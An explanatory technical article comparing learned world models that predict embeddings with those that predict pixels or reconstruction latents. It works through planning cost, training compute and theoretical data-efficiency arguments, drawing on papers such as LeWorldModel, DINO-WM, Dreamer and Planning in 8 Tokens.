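# Predicting embeddings or predicting pixels in learned world models

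## What a world model can be trained to predict

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, usually given an agent's actions. The agent, which might be a robot, a self-driving car or a video game character, can use the model to compare the likely results of several actions before taking any of them. The idea is older than deep learning. Since the 1950s, control engineers have used models that map a current state and an action to a next state. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces an early neural version to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a controller a second module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

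*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. Much of the disagreement is about images. A robot's main sensor is often a camera, and a model can learn to predict either the camera's next image or only a vector of numbers computed from that image. Advocates of predicting the vector argue that it takes less computation and less data. But the vector leaves out some of the information in the image, and it isn't obvious in advance which information will be lost.

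### Encoder, predictor and decoder

Suppose a robot arm stands over a table with a block on it. A camera looks down at the table, and someone hands the robot a photograph of the block in a different place. The robot's job is to push the block until the camera's view matches the photograph. (Push-T, a simulated task that many researchers use, is a version of this with a T-shaped block.)

Call the camera image at time $t$ $x_t$ and the arm's action $a_t$. Up to three networks take part. An encoder $E$ turns an image into a vector, or a grid of vectors, $z$. A predictor $P$ takes $z$ and an action and forecasts the next $z$. A decoder $D$ turns $z$ back into an image:

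$$z_t = E(x_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat x_t = D(z_t).$$

The hats mark the networks' estimates. The predictor usually receives the last few vectors instead of one, because a single image contains no information about speed.

The general word for $z$ is a latent. A reconstruction latent comes from an encoder whose training required a decoder to reproduce the image from the latent. Here, *embedding* means a latent from an encoder trained without that requirement. Embeddings are often small, but they need not be. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compresses such an image to 192 numbers. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) represents each image as a 14-by-14 grid of vectors with 384 numbers each, for a total of 75,264, half as many as in the image.

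### Planning with the model

To plan, the robot encodes the current image and then feeds each prediction back into the predictor along with the next action. Such a chain of predictions is a rollout. After $H$ steps it ends in a predicted embedding $\hat z_H$, and the planner scores the action sequence by the squared distance between that embedding and the embedding of the goal photograph $x_g$:

$$\hat z_0 = E(x_0), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = P(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad C(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}) = \lVert \hat z_H - E(x_g) \rVert^2.$$

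After the first two encodings, no image appears anywhere in this calculation.

The planner now needs an action sequence with a low cost. A common way to find one is the cross-entropy method (CEM), a search that samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again near them. CEM usually sits inside model predictive control (MPC), which means planning a short action sequence, executing some of it, observing the result and planning again. With the settings that Maes and colleagues use for Push-T, one round goes like this:

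1. The encoder turns the current camera image into $\hat z_0$ and the goal photograph into $z_g$.
2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and unit variance. Each sequence has five entries, and each entry bundles five consecutive actions, so a sequence covers 25 time steps.
3. The predictor rolls out every sequence for five steps, and the planner computes the cost of each.
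4. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, takes their mean and variance, and makes these the parameters of a new Gaussian.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, with each new Gaussian in place of the old one, up to 30 times. The mean of the last Gaussian is the plan.
6. The arm carries out the plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the procedure starts over.

Steps 1 to 5 are CEM, and step 6 turns it into MPC. Here the arm executes all 25 time steps before the next observation, while other versions of MPC execute only the first few. One round uses the encoder twice and never uses a decoder. It takes up to 45,000 individual predictions (300 sequences, five steps, 30 repetitions), so planning multiplies the compute needed for a single prediction by up to that number.

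CEM isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, and it gets harder to use as the number of action dimensions grows. Since the predictor is a differentiable network, a planner could instead follow the gradient of the cost with respect to the actions. Zhou and colleagues tried this, but only 28% of Push-T trials succeeded, compared with 86% using CEM. Replanning also helps, because errors build up along a rollout and a new image resets them. In a navigation task with two rooms and a door, their agent reached its goal 74% of the time when it executed one CEM plan without checking new images, and 96% of the time when it could replan.

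### Two questions about any model

Calling a world model "pixel" or "latent" tends to conflate what its training loss compares with what the system has to compute when it chooses an action. This causes confusion when the two differ. For example, Maes and colleagues list a model called IRIS among those that work in pixel space. Zhou and colleagues describe the same model as one that encodes images into tokens with an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce their input) and then predicts future tokens. Each description fits one part of the system, since the autoencoder's loss involves images and the predictor's target is a token.

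This split goes back to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which made the term popular in deep learning. Ha and Schmidhuber used an image loss to train an autoencoder that compressed frames of a car-racing game into 32 numbers. They then trained a recurrent network to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the action. A controller with 867 parameters drove the car using only these numbers and the recurrent network's memory, and it scored 906 on a task that counts as solved at 900. In a second game, they trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions and then moved it to the real game.

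The options since then run roughly from targets that contain everything in the image to targets that contain only what earns reward.

A world model can be trained to predict the next image itself. Many recent versions are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over repeated passes, called denoising steps, until a plausible image remains. Zhou and colleagues built one for comparison by adapting AVDC, an existing video generator, to produce the next image from the current image and an action. Training compares predicted images with real ones, and planning requires generating a full image for every predicted step.

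Most large video generators run diffusion on reconstruction latents. Engineers first train an autoencoder to compress images into latents and reconstruct the images from them, then train a diffusion network to produce the latents of future frames. Oasis, a playable imitation of Minecraft that Decart released in 2024, works this way. The diffusion network resembles an embedding model in that its target is a compressed latent, although people call these systems pixel models and their final output is pixels. The difference is that this latent has to keep enough information to redraw the whole frame, including details such as the wood grain of a table.

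*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduces Dreamer, an agent that learns its encoder, predictor and decoder together. One term of the loss compares the decoded image with the recorded one. Another compares predicted with actual reward, and a third penalises the gap between the latent forecast by the predictor and the one the encoder computes once the image arrives. The decoder is used only in this training. The agent then rolls out thousands of trajectories in latent space and uses them to train a policy, a network that maps latents to actions. When Dreamer acts, it updates its latent from the new image and runs the policy, without any search.

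DINO-WM trains without an image loss and uses an existing encoder, DINOv2, a vision network that other researchers had already trained on more than 100 million images. Zhou and colleagues freeze DINOv2 and train a predictor on top of it to minimize the squared distance between predicted and actual DINOv2 features. Because the encoder is frozen, it cannot degenerate during training, but it also cannot adapt to images of the robot's table.

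In LeWorldModel the encoder and predictor learn together from scratch. This opens the door to collapse, the failure in which an encoder makes embeddings easy to predict by discarding most or all information. If every image maps to the same vector, the prediction error is zero. Maes and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert P(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

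SIGReg projects the embeddings $Z$ of a batch of images onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each projection departs from a standard bell curve. The departure is large when every image has the same embedding. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this measure contributes to the training loss.

A world model can also be trained to predict targets that contain nothing about the image's appearance. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns latents that predict only the quantities its search uses, chiefly the reward for a move and the value of a position, which is the total reward expected from there. TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, also relies on reward and value, though its loss includes a term that matches predicted latents to encoded ones. In the block example, someone would have to define a reward for such a model, such as points for moving the block closer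 to one marked spot. Its latents may then omit anything that doesn't affect the points, so a photograph of a new goal could be of little use to it. When Zhou and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 without rewards, its plans reached no goals in any of four tasks, as one would expect if the reward had been keeping the latents informative.

| Prediction target | Example | What the training loss compares | What the system computes to choose an action |
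|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | AVDC, adapted to take actions | Generated image with recorded image | A full image for every predicted step, each over one or more denoising steps |
| Reconstruction latents, by diffusion | Oasis | Autoencoder: decoded with original image. Diffusion network: generated latent with encoded latent | Denoising steps on latents; a decoder pass wherever the policy or planner needs an image |
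| Latents trained with an image loss | Dreamer | Decoded with recorded image; predicted with actual reward; predicted with encoded latent | Latent update and policy; the rollouts happen earlier, to train the policy, and skip the decoder |
| Frozen pretrained features | DINO-WM | Predicted with actual DINOv2 features | Rollouts of features, then distance to the goal's features |
| Embeddings learned end to end | LeWorldModel | Predicted with actual embedding, plus a penalty against collapse | Rollouts of embeddings, then distance to the goal's embedding |
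| Latents trained on reward and value | MuZero, TD-MPC2 | Predicted with observed reward and estimated value (TD-MPC2 also matches latents) | Rollouts of latents, then predicted reward and value |

Researchers have worked more on some of the approaches in these rows than on others. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sorted 163 implemented systems by method and counted 63 diffusion models, 37 that generate their output piece by piece, 29 built on latent dynamics like Dreamer's, and five that predict embeddings. The survey concentrated on models that generate observations, so it undercounts those that predict embeddings. Still, far more generators than embedding predictors are available for comparison.

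### LeCun's case for embeddings

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 2022 position paper by Yann LeCun, makes the best-known argument for predicting embeddings. The world is only partly predictable, so nobody can forecast every pixel of every future frame of a video. LeCun's examples of unpredictable details are the texture of a carpet, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond. A model that outputs whole frames has to fill in those pixels anyway, and LeCun argues that predicting them accurately would take enormous resources.

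His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model trained to predict the embedding of a target from the embedding of its context. In a world model, the context is the current image and the target is a later one. Because the target also passes through an encoder, the encoder can omit the leaves, and the predictor then does not have to predict them.

LeCun's JEPA can handle several possible futures in two ways. Suppose a car is approaching a fork in the road. The encoder can map all futures that differ only in the roadside trees to the same embedding, which discards those differences. For a difference that matters, such as which branch the car takes, the predictor receives an extra variable, and each value of that variable gives a different prediction. Training has to balance four objectives: the context and target embeddings should each carry as much information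 as possible about their own inputs, the target embedding should be easy to predict from the context embedding, and the extra variable should carry as little information as possible. Without the last objective, the extra variable could carry the whole answer and the model could ignore the context.

LeCun (2025) repeated the argument on slides for a talk, writing that generative models "must predict every detail of the world". *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) adds a mathematical objection. To give each possible next image a proper probability, a model has to divide by a total over all possible images, and nobody can compute that total for data with this many dimensions.

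The mathematical objection is weaker against current video generators than it may seem, because diffusion models draw samples without ever computing the total. Each sample needs only a plausible arrangement of leaves, not the correct one. The objection about wasted computation still applies, since a network that generates images has to generate the leaves in every rollout, even if they don't affect the block.

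LeWorldModel and DINO-WM use only one of LeCun's two ways of handling uncertainty. Their encoders can ignore details, but neither model contains his extra variable. For a given history and action, each predictor outputs a single embedding and is trained on squared error. Suppose the block sometimes sticks to the table and sometimes slides. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is then the average of the two resulting embeddings, which may correspond to neither outcome. A network that predicts pixels by squared error has the same flaw, which appears as blur.

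### The case for pixels

The argument for pixels is simpler. The camera determines the target image, so the model can lower its error only by predicting that image better. LeCun grants this. Of the four standard architectures he compares, only the network that predicts the target directly, with one output for each input, cannot collapse. (He says that autoencoders can collapse too, but he means nearly the opposite problem, a latent with so much capacity that the network can reproduce almost anything.) However, Dawid and LeCun point out that a direct predictor can offer only one future.

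The targets of an embedding loss depend on the encoder as well as the data. Halving every embedding and adjusting the predictor to match cuts the squared prediction error to a quarter without making the model better at anything. If the embeddings keep shrinking, they collapse. Freezing the encoder or adding a term like SIGReg prevents this, but the error still depends on what the encoder keeps. Two groups can therefore compare prediction errors directly if they predict the same images, but not if they predict embeddings from different encoders.

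The guarantee holds only when the model predicts the image directly. A model that predicts reconstruction latents is again predicting the output of a learned encoder. The image loss stops that encoder from discarding everything, but it doesn't protect small things very well. A block that covers 1% of the frame accounts for 1% of the terms in a pixel-by-pixel error, so an autoencoder can have a low average error and still draw the block badly, even if the robot's whole task is to move that block.

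The Shanghai team agrees with LeCun that exact reconstruction should not be the final goal of a world model, but values reconstruction as a way to trace what a latent has failed to preserve. Two groups that build embedding models, Maes and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, already use it this way. They train decoders for their embeddings to see what the model predicted, but do not use the decoders in planning.

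## How much computation each kind of prediction takes

LeCun argues that a model wastes computation on carpets and leaves, but he doesn't say how much. Maes and colleagues give the size of each network and the search settings for Push-T, so a figure can be calculated for that task.

### One plan in numbers

A Push-T plan takes up to 45,000 predictions: 300 action sequences of five steps in each of 30 rounds. Suppose the search stays the same and only the prediction target changes:

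| Prediction target | Numbers per predicted frame | Numbers per plan |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel's embedding | 192 | 8.6 million |
| DINO-WM's grid of features | 75,264 | 3.4 billion |
| The image, in one pass | 150,528 | 6.8 billion |
| The image, in ten denoising steps | 150,528, ten times over | 68 billion |

DINO-WM's features contain half as many numbers as the image, while LeWorldModel's embedding contains 1/784 as many. Predicting features instead of pixels therefore doesn't guarantee a much smaller output.

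Output size is only a rough guide to computation. Most of these predictors are transformers, networks that process an image as a set of vectors called tokens. LeWorldModel uses one token per frame, and DINO-WM uses 196, one for each cell of its grid. As a rule of thumb, a transformer performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. LeWorldModel's predictor has about 10 million parameters and takes the last three frames as input, so a prediction takes about 60 million operations and a plan takes 2.7 trillion. The encoder is half the size but processes an image as 256 small patches, so encoding one image takes about 3 billion operations, as many as 50 predictions. The planner encodes only two images per plan, so encoding adds little to the total.

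The slides for *DDP-WM*, a 2026 method for speeding up DINO-WM, list 23 billion operations for DINO-WM on Push-T. If that figure is for one prediction, the same search takes about a quadrillion operations with DINO-WM, nearly 400 times as many as with LeWorldModel.

The count for any model of this kind has the same form:

$$\text{cost} \approx 2\,c_{\text{enc}} + K\,I\,H\,S\,c_{\text{pred}}(n) + M\,c_{\text{dec}}$$

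Here $K$ is the number of sequences, $I$ the number of search rounds, $H$ the number of steps in a rollout and $M$ the number of images the planner decodes. The three $c$ terms are the amounts of computation needed for one pass through each of the encoder, predictor and decoder. $S$ is the number of passes per prediction, which is one for LeWorldModel and DINO-WM and equals the number of denoising steps for a diffusion model. With ten denoising steps, 45,000 predictions take 450,000 passes.

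The cost of a predictor pass depends on $n$, the number of tokens the predictor reads. For a standard transformer layer whose tokens are vectors of length $d$, it is roughly

$$24\,n\,d^2 + 4\,n^2 d$$

operations. The first term is the work done on each token separately. The second is attention, in which the network compares every token with every other. Going from three tokens to 588 (three frames of 196) multiplies the first term by 196 and the second by 38,416. This is why people call the cost of a transformer quadratic. But the attention term starts out tiny, and it overtakes the first term only when $n$ exceeds $6d$. For vectors of 384 numbers, that happens at 2,304 tokens. At 588 tokens attention adds about a quarter to the cost, so cutting tokens saves computation roughly in proportion. With several frames of 784 tokens each, as in some video models, it can save a good deal more.

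### Why LeWorldModel plans faster than DINO-WM

Maes and colleagues found that, averaged over 50 runs, LeWorldModel took 0.98 seconds to make a plan and DINO-WM took 47 seconds. LeWorldModel, which has 15 million parameters, was therefore 48 times faster, well short of the factor of 400 expected from the arithmetic. A likely reason is that such a small network can't use a GPU's full capacity.

With the same budget of arithmetic operations, LeWorldModel succeeded in 90% of trials on Push-T and DINO-WM in 13%. On a task in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube, LeWorldModel succeeded in 74% and DINO-WM in 48%. I don't think DINO-WM's predictions caused its lower success rates.

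With its usual search, DINO-WM reached 92% on Push-T and slightly beat LeWorldModel on the cube task. On the smaller compute budget, it could try only a small fraction of the action sequences. When computation is limited, predictions that take less of it can raise the success rate by allowing a wider search.

Both models predict embeddings and neither uses a decoder to plan, so the factor of 48 doesn't show how much more computation predicting pixels takes. The gap comes mainly from the number of tokens. PLDM, an older embedding model in the same comparison, plans about as fast as LeWorldModel despite a very different training loss. Latents trained for reconstruction can also be small. Ha and Schmidhuber's had only 32 numbers per frame, a sixth of what LeWorldModel uses.

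Some studies compare planning with embeddings to planning with generated images. According to Wang and colleagues, V-JEPA 2-AC, an embedding model for robot arms, needs about 16 seconds per action, while planning with generated frames needs about four minutes. It is safest to compare such times within a single paper, because reported times for the same model can differ. The *DDP-WM* slides give DINO-WM's planning time on Push-T as about 120 seconds, two and a half times what Maes and colleagues measured.

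### When planning needs a decoder

A planner has to decode predicted embeddings into images only if some part of it takes images as input. LeWorldModel's planner compares only embeddings. If it compared images, it would have to decode the last step of every sequence, or 9,000 images per plan. If it also had to check every earlier step, for example to keep the arm out of a forbidden area, it would have to decode all 45,000 predicted embeddings. A model that predicts raw pixels produces a full image at every step, so it needs no decoder.

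Among models built on reconstruction latents, Dreamer acts without decoding, while Navigation World Models (NWM), a diffusion model that predicts what a moving robot will see, does decode. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in 8 Tokens*, trained a version of NWM on latents from SD-VAE, an image autoencoder that represents each frame with 784 tokens.

NWM's planner searches only over straight paths with a turn at the end, so each candidate consists of an endpoint and a final turn. It samples 80 candidates and rolls each one out for eight steps, which cover two seconds. Diffusion gives a different result each time, so the planner runs three rollouts per candidate, for a total of 1,920 predicted frames. It decodes only the last frame of each rollout, 240 images in all, and compares them with the goal image using LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity.

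The supplement to *Planning in 8 Tokens* reports prediction and decoding times separately. Predicting 784 tokens per frame over many denoising steps took 177.05 seconds, and decoding took 0.65 seconds. Skipping the decoder would have saved less than half a percent of the planning time.

### Cheaper generative models

Kim and colleagues reduced both the tokens and the steps. Their encoder, CompACT, represents an image with 16 or 8 tokens. It starts from the features of DINOv3, a frozen vision network that succeeded DINOv2. A small set of learned vectors gathers information from these features through attention, and a rounding step then turns each vector into one of about 64,000 codes. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct an older image autoencoder's tokens from these codes, and the autoencoder can then turn those tokens into a picture. CompACT's tokens are therefore reconstruction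 latents, although they draw on features that DINOv3 learned without reconstructing images. The decoder generates plausible versions of the textures and shadows that the codes leave out.

The world model predicts the codes of the next frame. It starts with all of them masked and fills them in over eight passes when there are 16 tokens and four when there are 8. Kim and colleagues tested it on two navigation datasets, RECON and SCAND. Trajectory error measures how far the plan deviates from the route the robot took, so lower is better.

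| Encoder and tokens per frame | Planning time | Error on RECON | Error on SCAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE, 784 | 178.78 s | 1.262 | 1.065 |
| FlexTok, 64 | 16.68 s | 1.484 | 1.578 |
| FlexTok, 16 | 14.48 s | 1.625 | 1.503 |
| CompACT, 16 | 5.78 s | 1.330 | 1.358 |
| CompACT, 8 | 4.83 s | 1.373 | 1.391 |

Planning with CompACT's 16 tokens is about 30 times faster than with SD-VAE. Kim and colleagues call the accuracy comparable, which is fair for RECON, where the error rises by 5%, but on SCAND it rises by 28%. FlexTok, another compact encoder, does worse than CompACT when it also uses 16 tokens, so what the tokens encode matters as well as how many there are.

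When prediction is this fast, decoding takes a significant share of the planning time. With CompACT, prediction took 1.34 seconds and decoding took 3.87, partly because the decoder has to generate so much missing detail. Comparing the codes directly, without producing images, cut total planning time to 2.15 seconds but raised the error on RECON from 1.330 to 1.379.

The supplement also offers an argument about how many bits planning needs. Let $o$ be the image, $z$ its latent and $a^*$ the best action. Entropy, $H$, is the average number of bits needed to specify something, and mutual information, $I$, is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Kim and colleagues call a latent sufficient for planning if it reveals as much about the best action as the image does:

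$$I(z;a^*) = I(o;a^*).$$

If a latent $z$ keeps all the information an image $o$ gives about the best action $a^*$, its entropy $H(z)$ must be at least $I(o;a^*)$, because a latent can't contain more information about the action than its own entropy. If every image has exactly one best action, this minimum equals $H(a^*)$, and an encoder that outputs only the best action reaches it.

An action made up of three numbers with 256 possible levels each takes at most 24 bits to specify. CompACT uses 128 to 256 bits per frame, while an uncompressed 224-by-224 image takes about 1.2 million bits.

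The encoder in the last step of the proof outputs the best action, so it has already done the planning. Its latent would be useless to a world model, which must also predict the results of all the other actions. The best action also depends on the goal, so a latent used for many goals must hold more than the best action for one. The proof shows that planning could need far fewer bits than an image contains, but not that 128 are enough or that CompACT keeps the right ones.

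The better evidence comes from experiments by Kim and colleagues, who trained a network to infer a robot arm's movement from the latents of two consecutive frames. The network explained 72% of the variance in movement with CompACT's 16 tokens and 68% with the older autoencoder's 256. However, they had fine-tuned only CompACT on the robot data. In a small test of lifting an object with a simulated arm, both versions succeeded 56% of the time.

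The number of denoising steps can also shrink without a new encoder. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford University, describes a robot controller built on a two-billion-parameter video generator. The generator runs diffusion on reconstruction latents, and the researchers insert the robot's actions and an estimate of future reward as extra latent frames. The network generates the actions, the predicted images and the reward estimate together. To act, the controller reads only the actions from their latent frame, so it decodes no images.

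On one H100 GPU, this takes 0.95 seconds with ten denoising steps, 0.61 with five and 0.16 with one. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the success rate was 67.1% with five steps and 66.4% with one. Estimates that assume diffusion needs dozens of passes will therefore overstate the computation it takes. But the test scored only the actions, so it didn't measure whether images from a single step are good enough for ranking plans.

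None of these times includes a search, in which Cosmos Policy compares eight candidate action sequences. For each one it runs 100 denoising steps: ten for the actions, five for each of three predicted futures, and five for each of 15 reward estimates. The search takes 4.9 seconds on eight H100s. LeWorldModel's search covers up to 9,000 sequences. Even with one denoising step, Cosmos Policy would take 24 minutes to score that many at 0.16 seconds each, though processing them in batches would shorten this. Cutting the steps to one reduces the computation by a factor of five or ten, but the network still has 200 times as many parameters as LeWorldModel's predictor.

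### Cheaper embedding planners

Embedding planners also became faster in 2026. *DDP-WM* saves computation because most of a scene stays still. A small network predicts which regions will change, a large transformer predicts only those regions (about 10 to 20% of the tokens), and a lightweight final step adjusts the background. On Push-T, it used 2.5 billion operations compared with DINO-WM's 23 billion, and planned in 16 seconds instead of about 120.

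*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving model that keeps the whole scene but compresses it. The model passes the features of a frozen DINOv3 through a small trained network that leaves one sixteenth of the tokens and shortens each from 1,024 numbers to 256. This compression makes collapse possible again, so the loss includes SIGReg. CEM would be too slow for a car, so the planner scores a fixed list of 256 trajectories once, rolling each out for eight frames, or four seconds.

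On 100 test scenes, with all models trained on the same 10 hours of video, the results on an A100 GPU were:

| Model | Time per scene | Final distance from the goal | Picked the true trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.7 s | 12.4 m | 6% |
| DINO-WM | 91.8 s | 3.9 m | 40% |
| JEPA-WM | 101.0 s | 4.0 m | 45% |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 0.8 s | 4.2 m | 27% |

The compressed model is more than 100 times faster than DINO-WM and its close relative JEPA-WM. It ends up almost as close to the goal but picks out the true trajectory less often. LeWorldModel is just as fast as the compressed model but far less accurate. LeWorldModel had to learn its encoder from 10 hours of video, while the others started with DINOv3, so its lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that one token is too few for a street scene.

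Zhu and colleagues also tested a version trained on 70 hours of video on all 12,146 scenes. Increasing the search from 256 trajectories to 8,192 cut the final distance from 4.0 metres to 2.8 but raised the time from 0.8 to 18.2 seconds. In all of these tests, the goal was the image that the car's camera recorded four seconds later. A car on the road doesn't have that image in advance, so the experiment tests the world model and not a complete driving system.

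Making fewer predictions reduces computation as much as making smaller ones. In *Fast-JEPA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor that takes the current embedding and a whole action sequence and outputs the final embedding in one pass, so scoring a five-step sequence takes one prediction instead of five. To start the search from a good guess, they use a second network, trained on recorded actions, to propose a plan step by step. After each of the first four steps, the world model predicts the outcome of the actions so far. The cross-entropy method (CEM) then searches near this plan.

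Let $W$ be the cost of a world-model prediction and $G$ the cost of proposing one step. For $N$ sequences per round, $I$ rounds and $H$ steps, the costs are

$$(NI+1)\,H\,W \;\text{ with rollouts}, \qquad H\,G + (H+NI)\,W \;\text{ with Fast-JEPA}.$$

With 64 sequences, two rounds and five steps, rollouts would take 645 predictions. Fast-JEPA takes 133, plus five calls to the proposal network.

Across four simulated tasks, including Push-T, Fast-JEPA succeeded 96.5% of the time and planned in 10.88 milliseconds, compared with 82.4% and 729.94 milliseconds for LeWorldModel on the same type of GPU. Most of the speedup comes from the shorter search, since planning still took only 20.54 milliseconds, with 96.1% success, when Zhang and colleagues put step-by-step rollouts back into Fast-JEPA. Success dropped to 68.2% without the proposed plan but was still 93.8% when the plan was used without any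 search, so the search adds only a few points to a controller that has already learned a lot from recorded actions.

Planning speed matters more under a deadline. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for planning and movement combined, LeWorldModel's success rate fell to 12%, while Fast-JEPA's was 88%.

Fast-JEPA starts from a proposed plan and skips the frames in between. Neither change depends on embeddings, and Cosmos Policy, a generative model, already does both.

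### Training and pretraining

Planning takes computation at every decision, while training is done once and many projects can share a pretrained encoder. The table gives training computation in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). The GPUs differ between papers, so only large differences in GPU-hours are meaningful.

| System and task | Pretrained network it relies on | Training on task data |
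|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, four simulated tasks | None | 18 GPU-hours in total |
| Fast-JEPA, the same four tasks | None | 6 GPU-hours in total |
| LeWorldModel, driving | None | 96 GPU-hours |
| DINO-WM, driving | DINOv3 | 44 GPU-hours |
| AD-E2E-JEPA, driving | DINOv3 | 20 GPU-hours |
| Cosmos Policy, four tasks on a real two-armed robot | Cosmos-Predict2 video generator | 384 GPU-hours |
| Cosmos Policy, RoboCasa | Cosmos-Predict2 video generator | 1,536 GPU-hours |

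In the driving comparison, LeWorldModel plans the fastest but takes the most computation to train, because it has to learn a large encoder from scratch. DINO-WM appears to take less only because its total leaves out the computation others used to train DINOv3. A laboratory that downloads the encoder doesn't have to repeat that training, but any claim that embedding prediction needs less computation overall has to include it.

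CompACT similarly uses more computation in training so that each later plan takes less. Its encoder and decoders have 775 million parameters, three times as many as the navigation world model that uses them, and training took 500,000 steps with 512 images each. Training a model that predicts embeddings can also take a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues mention WA-JEPA, a driving model that used 64 A800 GPUs for its first stage of training and 32 for its second.

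For a robot that replans all day, planning soon takes more computation than training. Training LeWorldModel takes about four and a half GPU-hours per simulated task. DINO-WM, at 47 seconds per plan, would use that much time in about 350 plans.

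## What theory says about data requirements

The other argument for predicting embeddings is that it requires less data, because a model should learn faster if it can ignore unpredictable details. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) built a toy environment simple enough to check much of this argument by hand.

### Two numbers of signal and 100 of noise

Each observation is a list of 102 numbers. The first two are the signal $s_t$, which behaves like the position of a block on a table. At every step, one of four actions, chosen at random, moves the signal by 0.3 in one direction, so $s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$. The other 100 numbers are noise, redrawn at every step from a standard normal distribution. The training set contains 20,000 transitions.

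Suppose a model predicts the whole next observation, and its loss is the squared error summed over all 102 numbers. The best guess for a fresh noise number is its mean, zero, and the expected squared error of that guess is 1. The losses of three possible predictors are then:

| What the predictor has learned | Error on the signal | Error on the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it always outputs zero) | 2.1 | 100 | 102.1 |
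| The signal stays near its last value | 0.09 | 100 | 100.09 |
| Each action moves the signal by 0.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A world model is useful for planning because it has learned what actions do, but here learning this lowers the loss by less than 0.1%.

The noise doesn't change which predictor is best, so with unlimited data, minimizing squared error would still lead to the predictor in the last row. With limited data, the model also fits accidental patterns in the noise. For a linear model with 105 inputs (the observation, the action and a constant), the standard formula for least squares gives an extra error on new data of about $100 \times 105 / 20{,}000 \approx 0.5$. That is almost six times what the model gains from learning the effects of actions. In a linear model this extra error stays in the 100 noise outputs, and the forecast of the signal is still exact. A neural network uses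 the same layers for all its outputs, so fitting the noise can also make its forecast of the signal worse.

Now suppose an encoder has to compress the observation into ten numbers from which a decoder can reconstruct it. Leaving out any one of the 102 numbers adds about 1 to the loss, whether it is signal or noise. The signal varies about 2% more because the actions move it, but that difference is too small to matter. The reconstruction loss therefore doesn't favor using two of the ten numbers for the signal. If the encoder kept ten directions at random, it would preserve about a tenth of the signal's variance on average.

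Scardecchia and Yang's temporal objective is a contrastive loss, which trains an encoder to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. A second network turns the next observation and the action into a vector. The encoder must map the current observation to a latent that lies closer to the vector from its own transition than to the vectors from 255 other transitions. Encoding the signal helps, since $s_t = s_{t+1} - a_t$, but encoding the current noise doesn't, because the next observation contains no information about it. The loss also rules out collapse, because an encoder that gave every observation the same latent would match pairs no better than chance.

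Scardecchia and Yang trained encoders with each loss alone and with both at equal weight. They then froze each encoder and trained three small networks on its latents: one to predict the next latent, a probe to recover the signal and a decoder to reconstruct the observation. With latents of 100 numbers, they found:

| Training loss | Error on the signal | Error on the next latent | Reconstruction |
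|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Baseline | Baseline, no better than for the raw observation | Good |
| Contrastive | About 100 times lower | About 100 times lower | Very poor |
| Both | Far lower | Almost 50 times lower | Nearly as good as with reconstruction alone |

With smaller latents, reconstruction alone lost the signal, while the combined loss recovered it at every size they tried, down to ten numbers.

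The combined latent is probably so predictable, despite containing nearly all of the noise, because the noise is much smaller in scale than the signal. Scardecchia and Yang measure prediction error as a share of the latent's total variance. If the two signal numbers were 50 times as large as the other 98, the noise would make up only 2% of that variance, and a decoder could still scale it back up. The noise itself would be as unpredictable as before, but the latent would suit a planner that compares squared distances, because the signal would dominate them.

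The experiment shows that a temporal loss can find a signal that reconstruction misses. It doesn't show how much data either loss needs, because the training set was always the same size. Scardecchia and Yang also chose two settings by checking how well the next signal could be recovered, which isn't possible for ordinary video, where nobody has labelled the signal. And noise that is completely new at every step is the easiest kind for a temporal loss to discard. (They went on to combine the two kinds of loss on robot videos, where the combination also helped.)

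### Reconstruction favours whatever varies most

In the toy environment all the numbers vary by about the same amount, but in photographs a few broad patterns of light and colour account for most of the variation between pixels. A linear autoencoder with a small latent keeps exactly those patterns, because keeping them reduces the squared error the most.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether these patterns are also the ones useful for classification. They filtered TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, to keep only the high-variance patterns that account for 90% of the pixel variance. A network trained on the filtered images classified 45% of test images correctly. When they instead kept only the low-variance patterns that account for 20% of the variance, accuracy was 55%. The low-variance images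 therefore contain more of the information the classifier needs, even though they look worse to a person.

Autoencoders also learn low-variance patterns last. Balestriero and LeCun found that the delay grows exponentially as the variance shrinks, which helps explain why accuracy keeps rising long after the reconstructions look good. They also trained two autoencoders on ten classes of photographs, one of them with an extra classification loss. Both had the same reconstruction error, but one reached about 50% accuracy and the other almost 90%. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a latent has the information a task needs in usable form.

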